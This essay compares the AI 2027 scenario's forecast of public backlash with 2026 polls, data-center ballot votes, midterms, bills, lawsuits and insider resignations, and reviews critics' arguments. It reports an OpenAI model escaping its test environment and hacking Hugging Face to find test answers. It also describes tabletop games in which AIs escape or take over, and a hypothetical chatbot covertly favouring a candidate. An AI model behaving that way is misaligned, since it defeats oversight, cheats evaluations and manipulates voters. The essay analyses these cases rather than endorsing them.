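Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In its *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026, 1 percent gave an answer that fits "advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so this is around ten of them. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the most important problem in October 2027.

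Twenty percent is a very high figure for this question. In September, the government and poor leadership received 30 percent, inflation 13 percent and immigration 10 percent, so AI at 20 percent would have ranked second.

Forecasters expect a large rise, but a smaller one. In July 2026, 96 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a combined estimate that 11.7 percent of Americans will name AI or computer technology in January 2028. The Metaculus page, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, lists reasons for a lower number, including that even very prominent issues score low on this question.

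Far more people call AI important when a survey lists it as an option. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey in which 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. Those figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues and could choose AI without giving up another.

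| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | By mid-November | Adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | 52% concerned, 9% excited |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Apparently September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, in EconoTimes | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Do you support an AI data center in your community? | 72% no, 21% yes |
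| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important for your vote? | 35% AI, 85% the economy |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | October 1–19 | Registered voters | How important is data center construction to your vote for Congress? | 30% extremely important |
| Gallup | September | About 1,000 adults | What is the country's most important problem? | 1% computers or technology |

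The simplest explanation for why people dislike AI but don't rank it high as an issue is that they have more immediate problems. Inflation has been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in October 2026, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). The AP-NORC Center found that 73 percent thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the midterm elections. Most people also hadn't lost anything to AI that they could easily see. Nearly three-quarters of workers didn't fear that technology would make their job obsolete.

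Gallup's 1 percent may also leave out people who are angry about AI but name a different problem. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data center will probably answer "the cost of living", and someone who thinks technology companies have bought the President will probably answer "the government".

AI came up more often on the campaign trail than the 1 percent figure would suggest. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, met a Presbyterian minister who ranked AI among her greatest concerns, in a county that Trump had won by more than 24 points. McMorrow had been getting similar questions throughout her campaign, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*. But people who attend a candidate's event in a small-town brewery follow politics more closely than most, and McMorrow had just published an AI plan and had reason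 to stress how much voters cared.

Congressional staff seem to have agreed that AI was a low priority for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and only 6 percent included AI or data centers.

Public concern about an issue can rise quickly. In January 2008, 38 percent of the people Gallup interviewed named an economic problem. By November, after the banking crisis, 77 percent did. Almost no one named terrorism in early September 2001, but 46 percent did in October, while the share naming an economic problem fell from 39 to 20 percent. So the 1 percent who named AI in September 2026 doesn't rule out the 20 percent that *AI 2027* forecasts for October 2027. Such a rise would require a shock, and the scenario's leak about Agent-4 is the kind that might cause it.

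### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). Voters sided against data centers on nearly all of the measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

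Polls had pointed to this result for months. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center near them and 48 percent strongly opposed one. With a national majority that large, many other towns would probably have voted the same way, although the places that did vote weren't a random sample, since opponents had presumably organized there.

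A ballot measure also avoids the problem of salience. A voter choosing a senator has to weigh AI against prices, health care and a war, while a voter answering a question about one data center only has to decide whether she wants it. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address".

The votes are hard to interpret as votes on AI because opponents mostly talk about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and some would have no objection to the same computers in another state. Others care what the building is for. McMorrow told Transformer about a construction worker who welcomed the data center jobs but wanted to be sure that what he was building wouldn't spy on him or kill children in another country.

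*AI 2027* has nothing like these votes, although OpenBrain's data centers use enormous amounts of power. The public in the scenario objects to AI's effect on jobs and later to the danger Agent-4 might pose to everyone. Real Americans organized much faster over local data centers than over job losses or dangerous AI.

### What the midterms were about

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on the same day and take control in January 2027. Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judges that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot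 measures.

The second view fits the surveys better. An unpopular president, high prices and a war are enough to explain a heavy defeat for the party in power. Hartig (2026) found in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, which matches the near-identical promises the parties make in *AI 2027*.

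AI mattered more to the campaigns' funders. Leading the Future and its affiliates spent more than $4 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. The group's backers include the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some observers thought the attention helped Bores. McMorrow began attacking the group before it had spent anything in her race, and told Transformer that "telling people what the money is makes that money toxic". In November, Transformer concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favoring safety rules had done well.

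This was a defeat for one part of the industry, but not purely a victory for the public over AI companies. Employees of Anthropic had donated to McMorrow, and several groups that favored safety rules spent money against Leading the Future. Voters may have had little idea who was paying for either side. *AI 2027* mentions lobbyists but not campaign spending by the industry, so it misses this fight.

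### Congress, the states and the courts

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
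- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the angry public of *AI 2027* wants, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, three months after OpenBrain builds superintelligence in the slowdown ending. All three bills would need the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI development, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

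The public seems to want more on AI safety than Congress has offered. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Safety is easy to support in a survey, and the question didn't mention China or cost. Still, with a majority that large, more politicians would normally have taken up the issue.

State governments have moved faster. McGuire writes that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centers. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act would originally have required outside safety reviews before a model's release, but legislators weakened it before it passed. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that focused on overriding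 state rules. *AI 2027* anticipates this in the footnote about preempting state legislation, but no state in the story passes a law for the White House to override.

States have also gone to court. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

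Lawsuits don't depend on AI being a top issue for voters. One bereaved family can start a case, and most states elect their attorney general, who can win attention by suing an unpopular company. But lawsuits are slow, and these concern products people already use. A ruling against OpenAI over how ChatGPT treats teenagers wouldn't decide whether the company may train a more capable model.

### A resignation instead of a leak

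The closest real event to the Agent-4 leak was the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, 13 months before the leak's date in the story. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

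By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) also gives the company's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

It is difficult to tell how many ordinary people Coxon reached. Gallup began its September interviews on the 1st, probably before most people had heard of Coxon, so the 1 percent figure isn't a reliable measure of Coxon's reach. The AP-NORC survey that found 64 percent worried about speed came later in the month, but a single survey can't show a change.

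Coxon's warning was also weaker evidence than the memo in *AI 2027*. The whistleblower in the story reveals a secret system and the company's own findings about it. Coxon mainly gave an expert's judgment of two well-known companies, and other researchers had been giving similar warnings for years. The 2006 disclosure about American phone records had the same weakness until Edward Snowden produced a document.

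The government's response was slower and more scattered than the one in the story. Congress passed nothing in the following three months, which is not unusual given that the median for older weapons and surveillance programs was 21 months. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But it had begun that investigation in the summer, so Coxon can't have caused it.

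A few people have turned to violence. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, described hostility to AI in April as starting to become violent. That month, police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Neither attack injured anyone. Nobody in *AI 2027* attacks an executive or a local politician over AI. One person can carry out such an attack, so these two are poor evidence of how millions of people feel. Violence in 1968 also lost votes for the cause it was meant to help.

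### The story against the record

In this table, the story is "late" if an event happened in reality before its date in *AI 2027*, and "early" if that date has arrived but the event hasn't happened.

| *AI 2027* | Real events by early December 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest in Washington. | The largest known rally against AI drew around 1,000. | Early or wrong |
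| Late 2026: Many workers fear that AI will take their jobs. | 27 percent fear that technology will make theirs obsolete. | Roughly right |
| July 2027: OpenBrain's net approval is −35 percent. | The balance of opinion on AI is between −20 and −43. | Late |
| August 2027: The White House races on because of China, despite public dislike of AI. | President Trump opposes slowing down for the same reason. | Late |
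| October 2027: An insider's warning sets off a massive backlash. | Coxon's resignation gets a surge of attention. | Late, and the real reaction was milder |
| October 2027: Congress subpoenas OpenBrain's executives. | The Federal Trade Commission subpoenas two companies. | Partly right, from a different part of the government |
| October 2027: 20 percent name AI as the top problem. | 1 percent did in September 2026. | Not due yet, but a long way off |
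| 2028: The parties make similar promises on AI. | Few people think either party has an advantage. | Right so far |
| People mostly object to losing their jobs. | They also object to electricity bills, water use, surveillance and harm to children. | Too narrow |
| Towns, states and courts do almost nothing. | Dozens of towns vote, states pass laws and nine states sue OpenAI. | Wrong |

*AI 2027* was most accurate about the national mood. It correctly predicted that the public would dislike AI and that the White House would cite China as a reason to continue anyway. It overestimated marches and greatly underestimated local government, perhaps because it focused on a race between two countries, to which local planning meetings seemed irrelevant.

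### What the companies changed

As of early December 2026, no march, vote or lawsuit seems to have stopped a leading company from training a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the second half of the year, but security failures and the companies' own judgment explain those pauses at least as well as public pressure does. By September, leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They may have been responding partly to the public mood, but they had also just seen their own models get out of control.

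Pressure has had a clearer effect on products, especially those for children. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which added parental controls to ChatGPT a month later. Character.AI, a companion service facing several such suits, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The company went bankrupt in October 2026.

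Customers won a smaller concession in early 2026. Landymore's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* reported that large numbers of ChatGPT users announced they were moving to Anthropic's Claude when OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department. OpenAI kept the contract, but Altman soon said it would add wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. McMorrow's impression was that Michigan voters use AI and "don't wholly dislike it", which may be why boycotts of this kind tend to send people from one chatbot to another.

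Data centers are the most physical limit on what the companies can build, and local votes could eventually tighten that limit. So far, a developer that loses in one town can usually try the next. If enough towns refuse, sites with cheap power will become harder to find. The companies would then have to train smaller models, pay communities much more, or build abroad.

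## Are the publics in these stories too passive?

Real towns, states and courts did far more about AI in 2026 than they do in *AI 2027*. Several critics think AI forecasts underestimate the public in other ways too. Most of these critics are writing about *AI 2040* or AI policy in general, so some of their objections apply to *AI 2027* better than others.

### No politician wants to ban AI

Some AI policy experts expect a manageable backlash, in which people ask for rules and a competent government provides them. A writer originally from Hungary calls this naive on the blog *Artificial Debates*. The writer expects an opportunistic political force to notice how much people dislike AI and build a professional movement around the radical demand to "ban it".

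The writer gives three reasons. First, a radical slogan is easier to sell than a moderate policy, as "build a wall" was compared with managed immigration. Second, many voters need no persuading. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, two groups that are overwhelmingly worried about AI make up 45 percent of the population, and even in the friendliest group more people are concerned (46 percent) than excited (42 percent). Third, a populist can ask why anyone is building a technology that might take everyone's job or kill them, and the industry has never given the public a good answer.

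Most voters in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* want AI to stop, and large parts of the public in *AI 2040* would prefer a complete shutdown, but nobody in either scenario builds a party or a campaign around this wish. *Artificial Debates* says that voters like these "need a vehicle", and *AI 2027* doesn't give them one. New Consensus does in "Imagine", where Kate Park gives a viral speech. Ukraine's president, who played an accidental president on television before becoming one, sees himself in it. But Park wants the country to own AI rather than ban it.

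The blog's main precedent is Prohibition, when America banned alcohol for 13 years although many people liked it. This shows that a democracy can take drastic action against a popular product, but the national ban began in 1920, 27 years after campaigners founded the Anti-Saloon League. Populists can sometimes move faster. In Britain, Nigel Farage launched the Brexit Party in April 2019, and six weeks later it won the country's European Parliament election with about 30 percent of the vote. He was already famous, and people had argued about his cause for years. Even so, Britain didn't leave the European Union until January 2020. A similar party could probably form within the time *AI 2027* allows, but it would struggle to change policy before the committee voted.

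### One president and no Congress

Dave Friedman complains that the president in *AI 2040* barely has to deal with Congress, courts, states or property owners. This is part of his broader argument about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. He thinks governments are good at particular tasks, and that fear doesn't make them good at others. China can direct companies and allocate land and electricity, but it is bad at independent audits and honest disclosure. America has stronger legal institutions but can't reorganize an industry quickly. He argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths.

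He also rejects what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics, in which leaders change their minds once they understand the stakes. Leaders might understand the danger and still care more about keeping power or staying ahead. Voters might likewise believe the warnings about AI and still care more about their electricity bills.

The institutions missing from the scenarios could help citizens block AI development, or help companies block a slowdown. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks after the seizure. Courts can therefore act within the few months the scenarios allow, though here they protected companies from the government.

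Replying to critics who find the politics of *AI 2040* unrealistic, thezvi argues that big political changes look hopelessly naive until the mood shifts, and then they happen. He quotes another commentator, who compares today's objections to estimating, in January 2020, the odds of Donald Trump's COVID unemployment benefits. Those benefits are a good example of how fast Congress can move, but they gave people money. A slowdown would stop some of the world's richest companies from using equipment they had already paid for, so they would resist it much harder.

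Kokotajlo has accepted part of the criticism. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, an August 2026 interview, he regretted that basically nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because China would then take the talks more seriously and because many Americans want regulation whatever China does. He told 80,000 Hours that this order is also more plausible. It would give Congress and voters a role before 2029.

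He also gave the election a larger role than summaries of the story suggest. He told Lawfare that whoever wins in 2028 carries out the plan they argued for in the debates, so voters choose between plans if the candidates favor different ones. This makes the public in *AI 2040* much less passive than in *AI 2027*, where the candidates promise nearly the same things.

### Should voters demand a takeover?

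One reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that *AI 2040* leaves out an obvious vote-winner, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader predicts that candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution. The reader also argues that a deal with China that leaves the companies private makes little sense, because a government that believes superintelligence is coming and dangerous wouldn't leave it in private hands, and one that doesn't believe this has no reason to make a deal.

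Private ownership under strict federal licenses is a middle option. American companies have owned nuclear reactors this way since the 1950s, even though everyone understood that the technology was dangerous. The reader also overstates the president's powers. The Defense Production Act, which the comment cites as authority, once let the government requisition property in general, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president seizing OpenAI would probably need a new law, or would risk losing in court as Truman did.

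Kokotajlo has a different objection to nationalizing the AI companies. He wants several countries to have leading companies, because if they are all in one country, its government can nationalize them and, as he told Lawfare, "now one man controls all the AIs". That is a good reason not to recommend nationalization, but the public might demand it anyway. He told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything in *AI 2040* besides the main recommendations as a prediction. That includes the lack of a popular campaign for nationalization, which is doubtful given how unpopular the companies are. In *AI 2027*, officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain, but the public never calls for it.

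In 2026 politicians discussed a milder version. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* cited reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring stakes in the big AI companies, and that Sam Altman had floated giving the government shares in OpenAI. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen*, notes that Trump's idea closely resembles Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, sees Democrats, Republicans and the technology companies converging on a public stake in AI wealth.

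The reader was right that ownership could become a major political issue, but much of the pressure has come from politicians and executives rather than from crowds. Shares would also give the public money without necessarily giving it any control, which may be why a chief executive would offer them. A company that fears a takeover in 2028 might accept a small public stake in 2026 to avoid it.

### Insiders at the center

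James O'Sullivan teaches at University College Cork and studies technology and culture. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he objects to the whole way people talk about superintelligence. He argues that AI executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, which gives them authority and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. He says this also draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose employers use software to time their movements and fire the slow ones.

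One of O'Sullivan's examples is OpenAI's crisis in November 2023. The board fired Altman over doubts about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and board members were resigning. He concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with money and control. *AI 2027* has a very similar episode, in which employee protests save OpenBrain's CEO.

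O'Sullivan doesn't discuss *AI 2027*, and his criticism fits only part of it. The story follows executives and officials closely and describes everyone else in percentages. But its insiders make catastrophic mistakes in one ending and take control of the future in the other, so a reader could easily finish it trusting AI companies less. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and argues against secret development.

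The claim about attention is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may still be distracted, since they only have time to pass so many bills.

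O'Sullivan also describes what an active public could look like. Unions have negotiated limits on software that manages workers. Towns could give citizens' assemblies real authority over facial recognition, and the public could own some of the computers. People don't need to wait for a leak or understand how a model works to take part in any of this, just as they don't need to understand engines to debate transport policy. The scenarios have very little of this slow, local politics, which wouldn't make an exciting story.

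### Can a forecast make people passive?

O'Sullivan worries that people will learn helplessness, believing they can't shape technology and must leave it to visionary engineers. Someone who reads that a committee will settle humanity's future within a few weeks has less reason to join a union or a campaign. If enough people react this way, the forecast of a passive public becomes partly self-fulfilling.

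Forecasts sometimes discourage people. In *Projecting Confidence* (Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, 2020), people played an election game in which voting cost them something, and they voted less when a forecast gave one side a high probability of winning. Frightening messages may also produce more talk than action. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested 11 approaches across 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information online, but none of the approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

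These experiments used short messages, while *AI 2027* is a long story with two endings, one of which shows pressure working. The story could also have the opposite effect and alarm readers into organizing. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, says in a footnote to *AI 2027* that it is not trying to make its prediction come true and hopes the events never happen. The team later published *What you can do about AI 2027*, which says the world would be safer if the public understood the risks of superintelligence and outsiders closely examined companies' safety arguments. It encourages readers to join the public discussion, talk to friends and family, and donate. It also asks them not to do anything extreme and uncooperative, even though time may be short.

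The post encourages readers to act, but most of its advice is about careers. It lists fellowships and jobs in policy, technical research, journalism and security, but has only one sentence on organized public advocacy, which it says "may also play an important role". It doesn't mention voting or calling a legislator. In the comments, a PauseAI volunteer described lobbying officials and holding a protest while keeping an unrelated job. According to the volunteer, a representative's office said that the repeated calls and emails had made it more aware of AI risk. This is only one activist's account, but any reader could try the same approach.

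*AI 2040* gives readers a more active role. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks them to hold politicians to the standard of Plan A, which only makes sense if voters have some power.

The stories may have been better at spreading the idea of an inevitable race. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who commented on drafts of *AI 2040*, thinks it reinforces a harmful story about racing China. He would rather it said that nobody can win such a race, because the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but said he wanted to start from what policymakers already believe.

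In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the government could pause if AI got out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He took the possibility seriously, which can count as a success for *AI 2027*, but he also gave the same reason for continuing that OpenBrain's leaders give in the scenario. American officials had seen China as a rival for years, so he probably didn't get the idea from *AI 2027*.

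### The case for expecting passivity

Defenders of *AI 2027* can accept many of these criticisms and still expect the public to fail. They reason that the decisive period lasts only months, the important facts are secret, leaders care more about China than about public opinion, and AI weakens citizens' leverage.

The public may have little time to respond. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take from a few months to a year, though he is very uncertain. His group has acted out this period in about 100 tabletop exercises, and he told 80,000 Hours that the public in them is "very angry, but usually doesn't accomplish much".

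The exercises are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The group used some of them to write *AI 2027*, so they can't independently confirm it, and players bring their own beliefs about how the public behaves. Most of the games begin when AI is a few months from automating AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns, which leaves too little time to found a party or spend two years organizing. The games can therefore show that a public that starts late usually fails, but not what happens if it starts early.

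Kokotajlo's own median forecast for the automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about 25 months after early December 2026. The median delay between disclosure and policy change for past weapons and surveillance programs was 21 months. A public that began to organize in 2026 could therefore achieve something before the decisive period starts, though with little time to spare.

**Secrecy.** In *AI 2027*, secrecy delays the public's reaction but doesn't prevent it, because there is a leak. In 2026 people learned of some alarming events much sooner. In July an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo considers this worse than any misbehavior *AI 2027* predicted for 2026. But at least two weeks after the news, he complained to Lawfare that OpenAI was releasing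 the details only a few at a time. People knew something had gone wrong but couldn't judge how serious it was.

A frightening incident can apparently outweigh fear of China. In the tabletop games, presidents often let the situation get out of control, then suddenly reverse course, for example after an AI escapes from a data center. In three or four games, governments had shut down most of the world's AI data centers by the end. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these reversals usually come too late.

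After the Hugging Face hack, he lowered his estimate of the chance that America simply races ahead from 30 to 20 percent, according to Lawfare. He has also been pleasantly surprised that the Trump administration is more willing to confront AI companies than the White House in *AI 2027*. The premise therefore looks weaker than in 2025, but mostly because of incidents and politicians' own quarrels with the companies rather than public pressure.

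*Liberty by Design* argues most clearly that people have leverage because companies, governments and armies need them. They can refuse illegal orders, warn the public or leave. Most soldiers won't fire on civilians, which makes it harder to stage a coup. A fully automated army or company has no such restraint. People could also lose leverage as voters. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly favors one candidate. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare, cited research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington in which subtly biased chatbots changed users' opinions.

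Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts in *My response to AI 2027* that the balance of power would shift so far. He argues that the story gives the leading AI godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people in the same story can expect cures for cancer and even aging by 2029 and so should have much better protection against weapons too. This is a strong objection to how easily the AI kills everyone, but only an indirect one to the public's political weakness, because better protection doesn't give people more influence over Congress. Buterin also says his arguments become more convincing the longer AI takes to arrive.

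The table shows what would happen if only one premise were false.

| False premise | What changes |
|---|---|
| The decisive period lasts months. | Leaks, lawsuits and at least one election can happen before the decision is final. |
| The important facts are secret. | People get angry sooner, but they have little time, and leaders can still cite China. |
| Rivalry with China overrides opinion. | Leaders lose their best reason to ignore the public, but the companies still want to continue. |
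| AI weakens citizen leverage. | Strikes and refusals still threaten leaders, but people must organize them within months. |

The short timeline is the most important premise because those about secrecy and China partly depend on it. If each of 25 insiders has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret in any month, they will probably keep it for nine months, but the chance of a leak within four years is about 70 percent. A lead of two or three months over China also matters much less if AI improves slowly, since a country that pauses briefly can catch up.

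More time doesn't help the public if people lose their leverage in the meantime. In *AI 2040*, people have a decade to act but lose the power to strike along with their jobs. If AI develops slowly, the premise about leverage matters most, and the public needs to secure lasting legal rights while leaders still depend on its work.

### If AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for a slower future is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Adoption usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt AI especially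 slowly, partly because of regulation.

If AI follows this pattern, ordinary politics has time to work. Unions can bargain over each new tool, courts can decide who pays for accidents, and voters can replace a government several times. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to be supervising AI, which would let employees keep some leverage.

*AI 2027* doesn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI before the decisive vote. OpenBrain uses its AI for its own research, inside its own data centers, so superintelligence could arrive while the public is still waiting for useful products. Slow adoption might make people more passive, since fewer of them would have lost anything by then. But a superintelligence in a data center can't do much until people connect it to banks, factories or weapons, and they could refuse. In *AI 2027*, people connect it quickly because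 they fear China.

Progress in 2026 supports part of each view. Frazier told Kokotajlo on Lawfare that AI was solving the hardest mathematical problems one after another, though most economic statistics still looked normal that summer. He also mentioned research by Kapoor and others that found AI weak at generating original research ideas. Kokotajlo answered that even *AI 2027* doesn't have AI automating research until mid-2027. How fast AI can improve AI is the question that matters for the public, and slow adoption elsewhere doesn't settle it.

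The two sides have argued directly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a reply called "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" and later "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", in which both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Someone who doubts that such an explosion will happen can therefore still support the transparency rules that would help the public detect one.

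Buterin, whom thezvi quotes, doesn't know which world he lives in. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. This would give voters something specific to demand. But thezvi doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, since people have ignored similar red lines before. The unemployment trigger also would not have been reached in *AI 2027* by the time the committee votes, when unemployment has risen by only one percentage point.

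### Would voters care, and about the right things?

The scenarios might instead make the public too active. In both *AI 2040* and "Imagine", AI dominates the 2028 election, and *AI 2027* predicts that 20 percent of Americans will name it as the country's main problem, compared with 1 percent in September 2026. *Artificial Debates* argues that a skilled populist could close this gap, because so many people already dislike AI. A skeptic can answer that Americans have felt this way since at least 2023 without voting on it. The 2028 primaries will be a good test. If a well-known candidate promises to ban advanced AI and still loses badly, most voters probably don't care as much as *Artificial Debates* expects.

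Even an angry public might put pressure on the wrong thing. Before the 2026 midterms, the security expert Bruce Schneier saw an opening for candidates of either party to oppose the harms of AI in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. But he also wanted organizers to look beyond data centers, which people notice locally, and campaign against the industry's influence over government.

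Local opposition to data centers might slow AI research less than its supporters hope. Kokotajlo roughly guessed on Lawfare that research with a tenth of the computing power would be about three times slower. On that estimate, halving computing power would make research only about 1.4 times slower. Even if residents won a political victory that large, a step that would have taken six months would take only about ten weeks longer. In Boaz Barak's story, a construction slowdown makes things worse by leaving good AI to the richest customers.

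Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about another way public pressure could go wrong. In roughly two of the games that began with a deal between America and China, governments kept cutting computing power without finding out what researchers were doing with the rest. They made little progress on safety because few people could study the AIs. Then a new administration took office and "let off the brakes", and the AIs took over. A public that wanted AI to slow down would have had a slowdown for several years, until the next election ended it.
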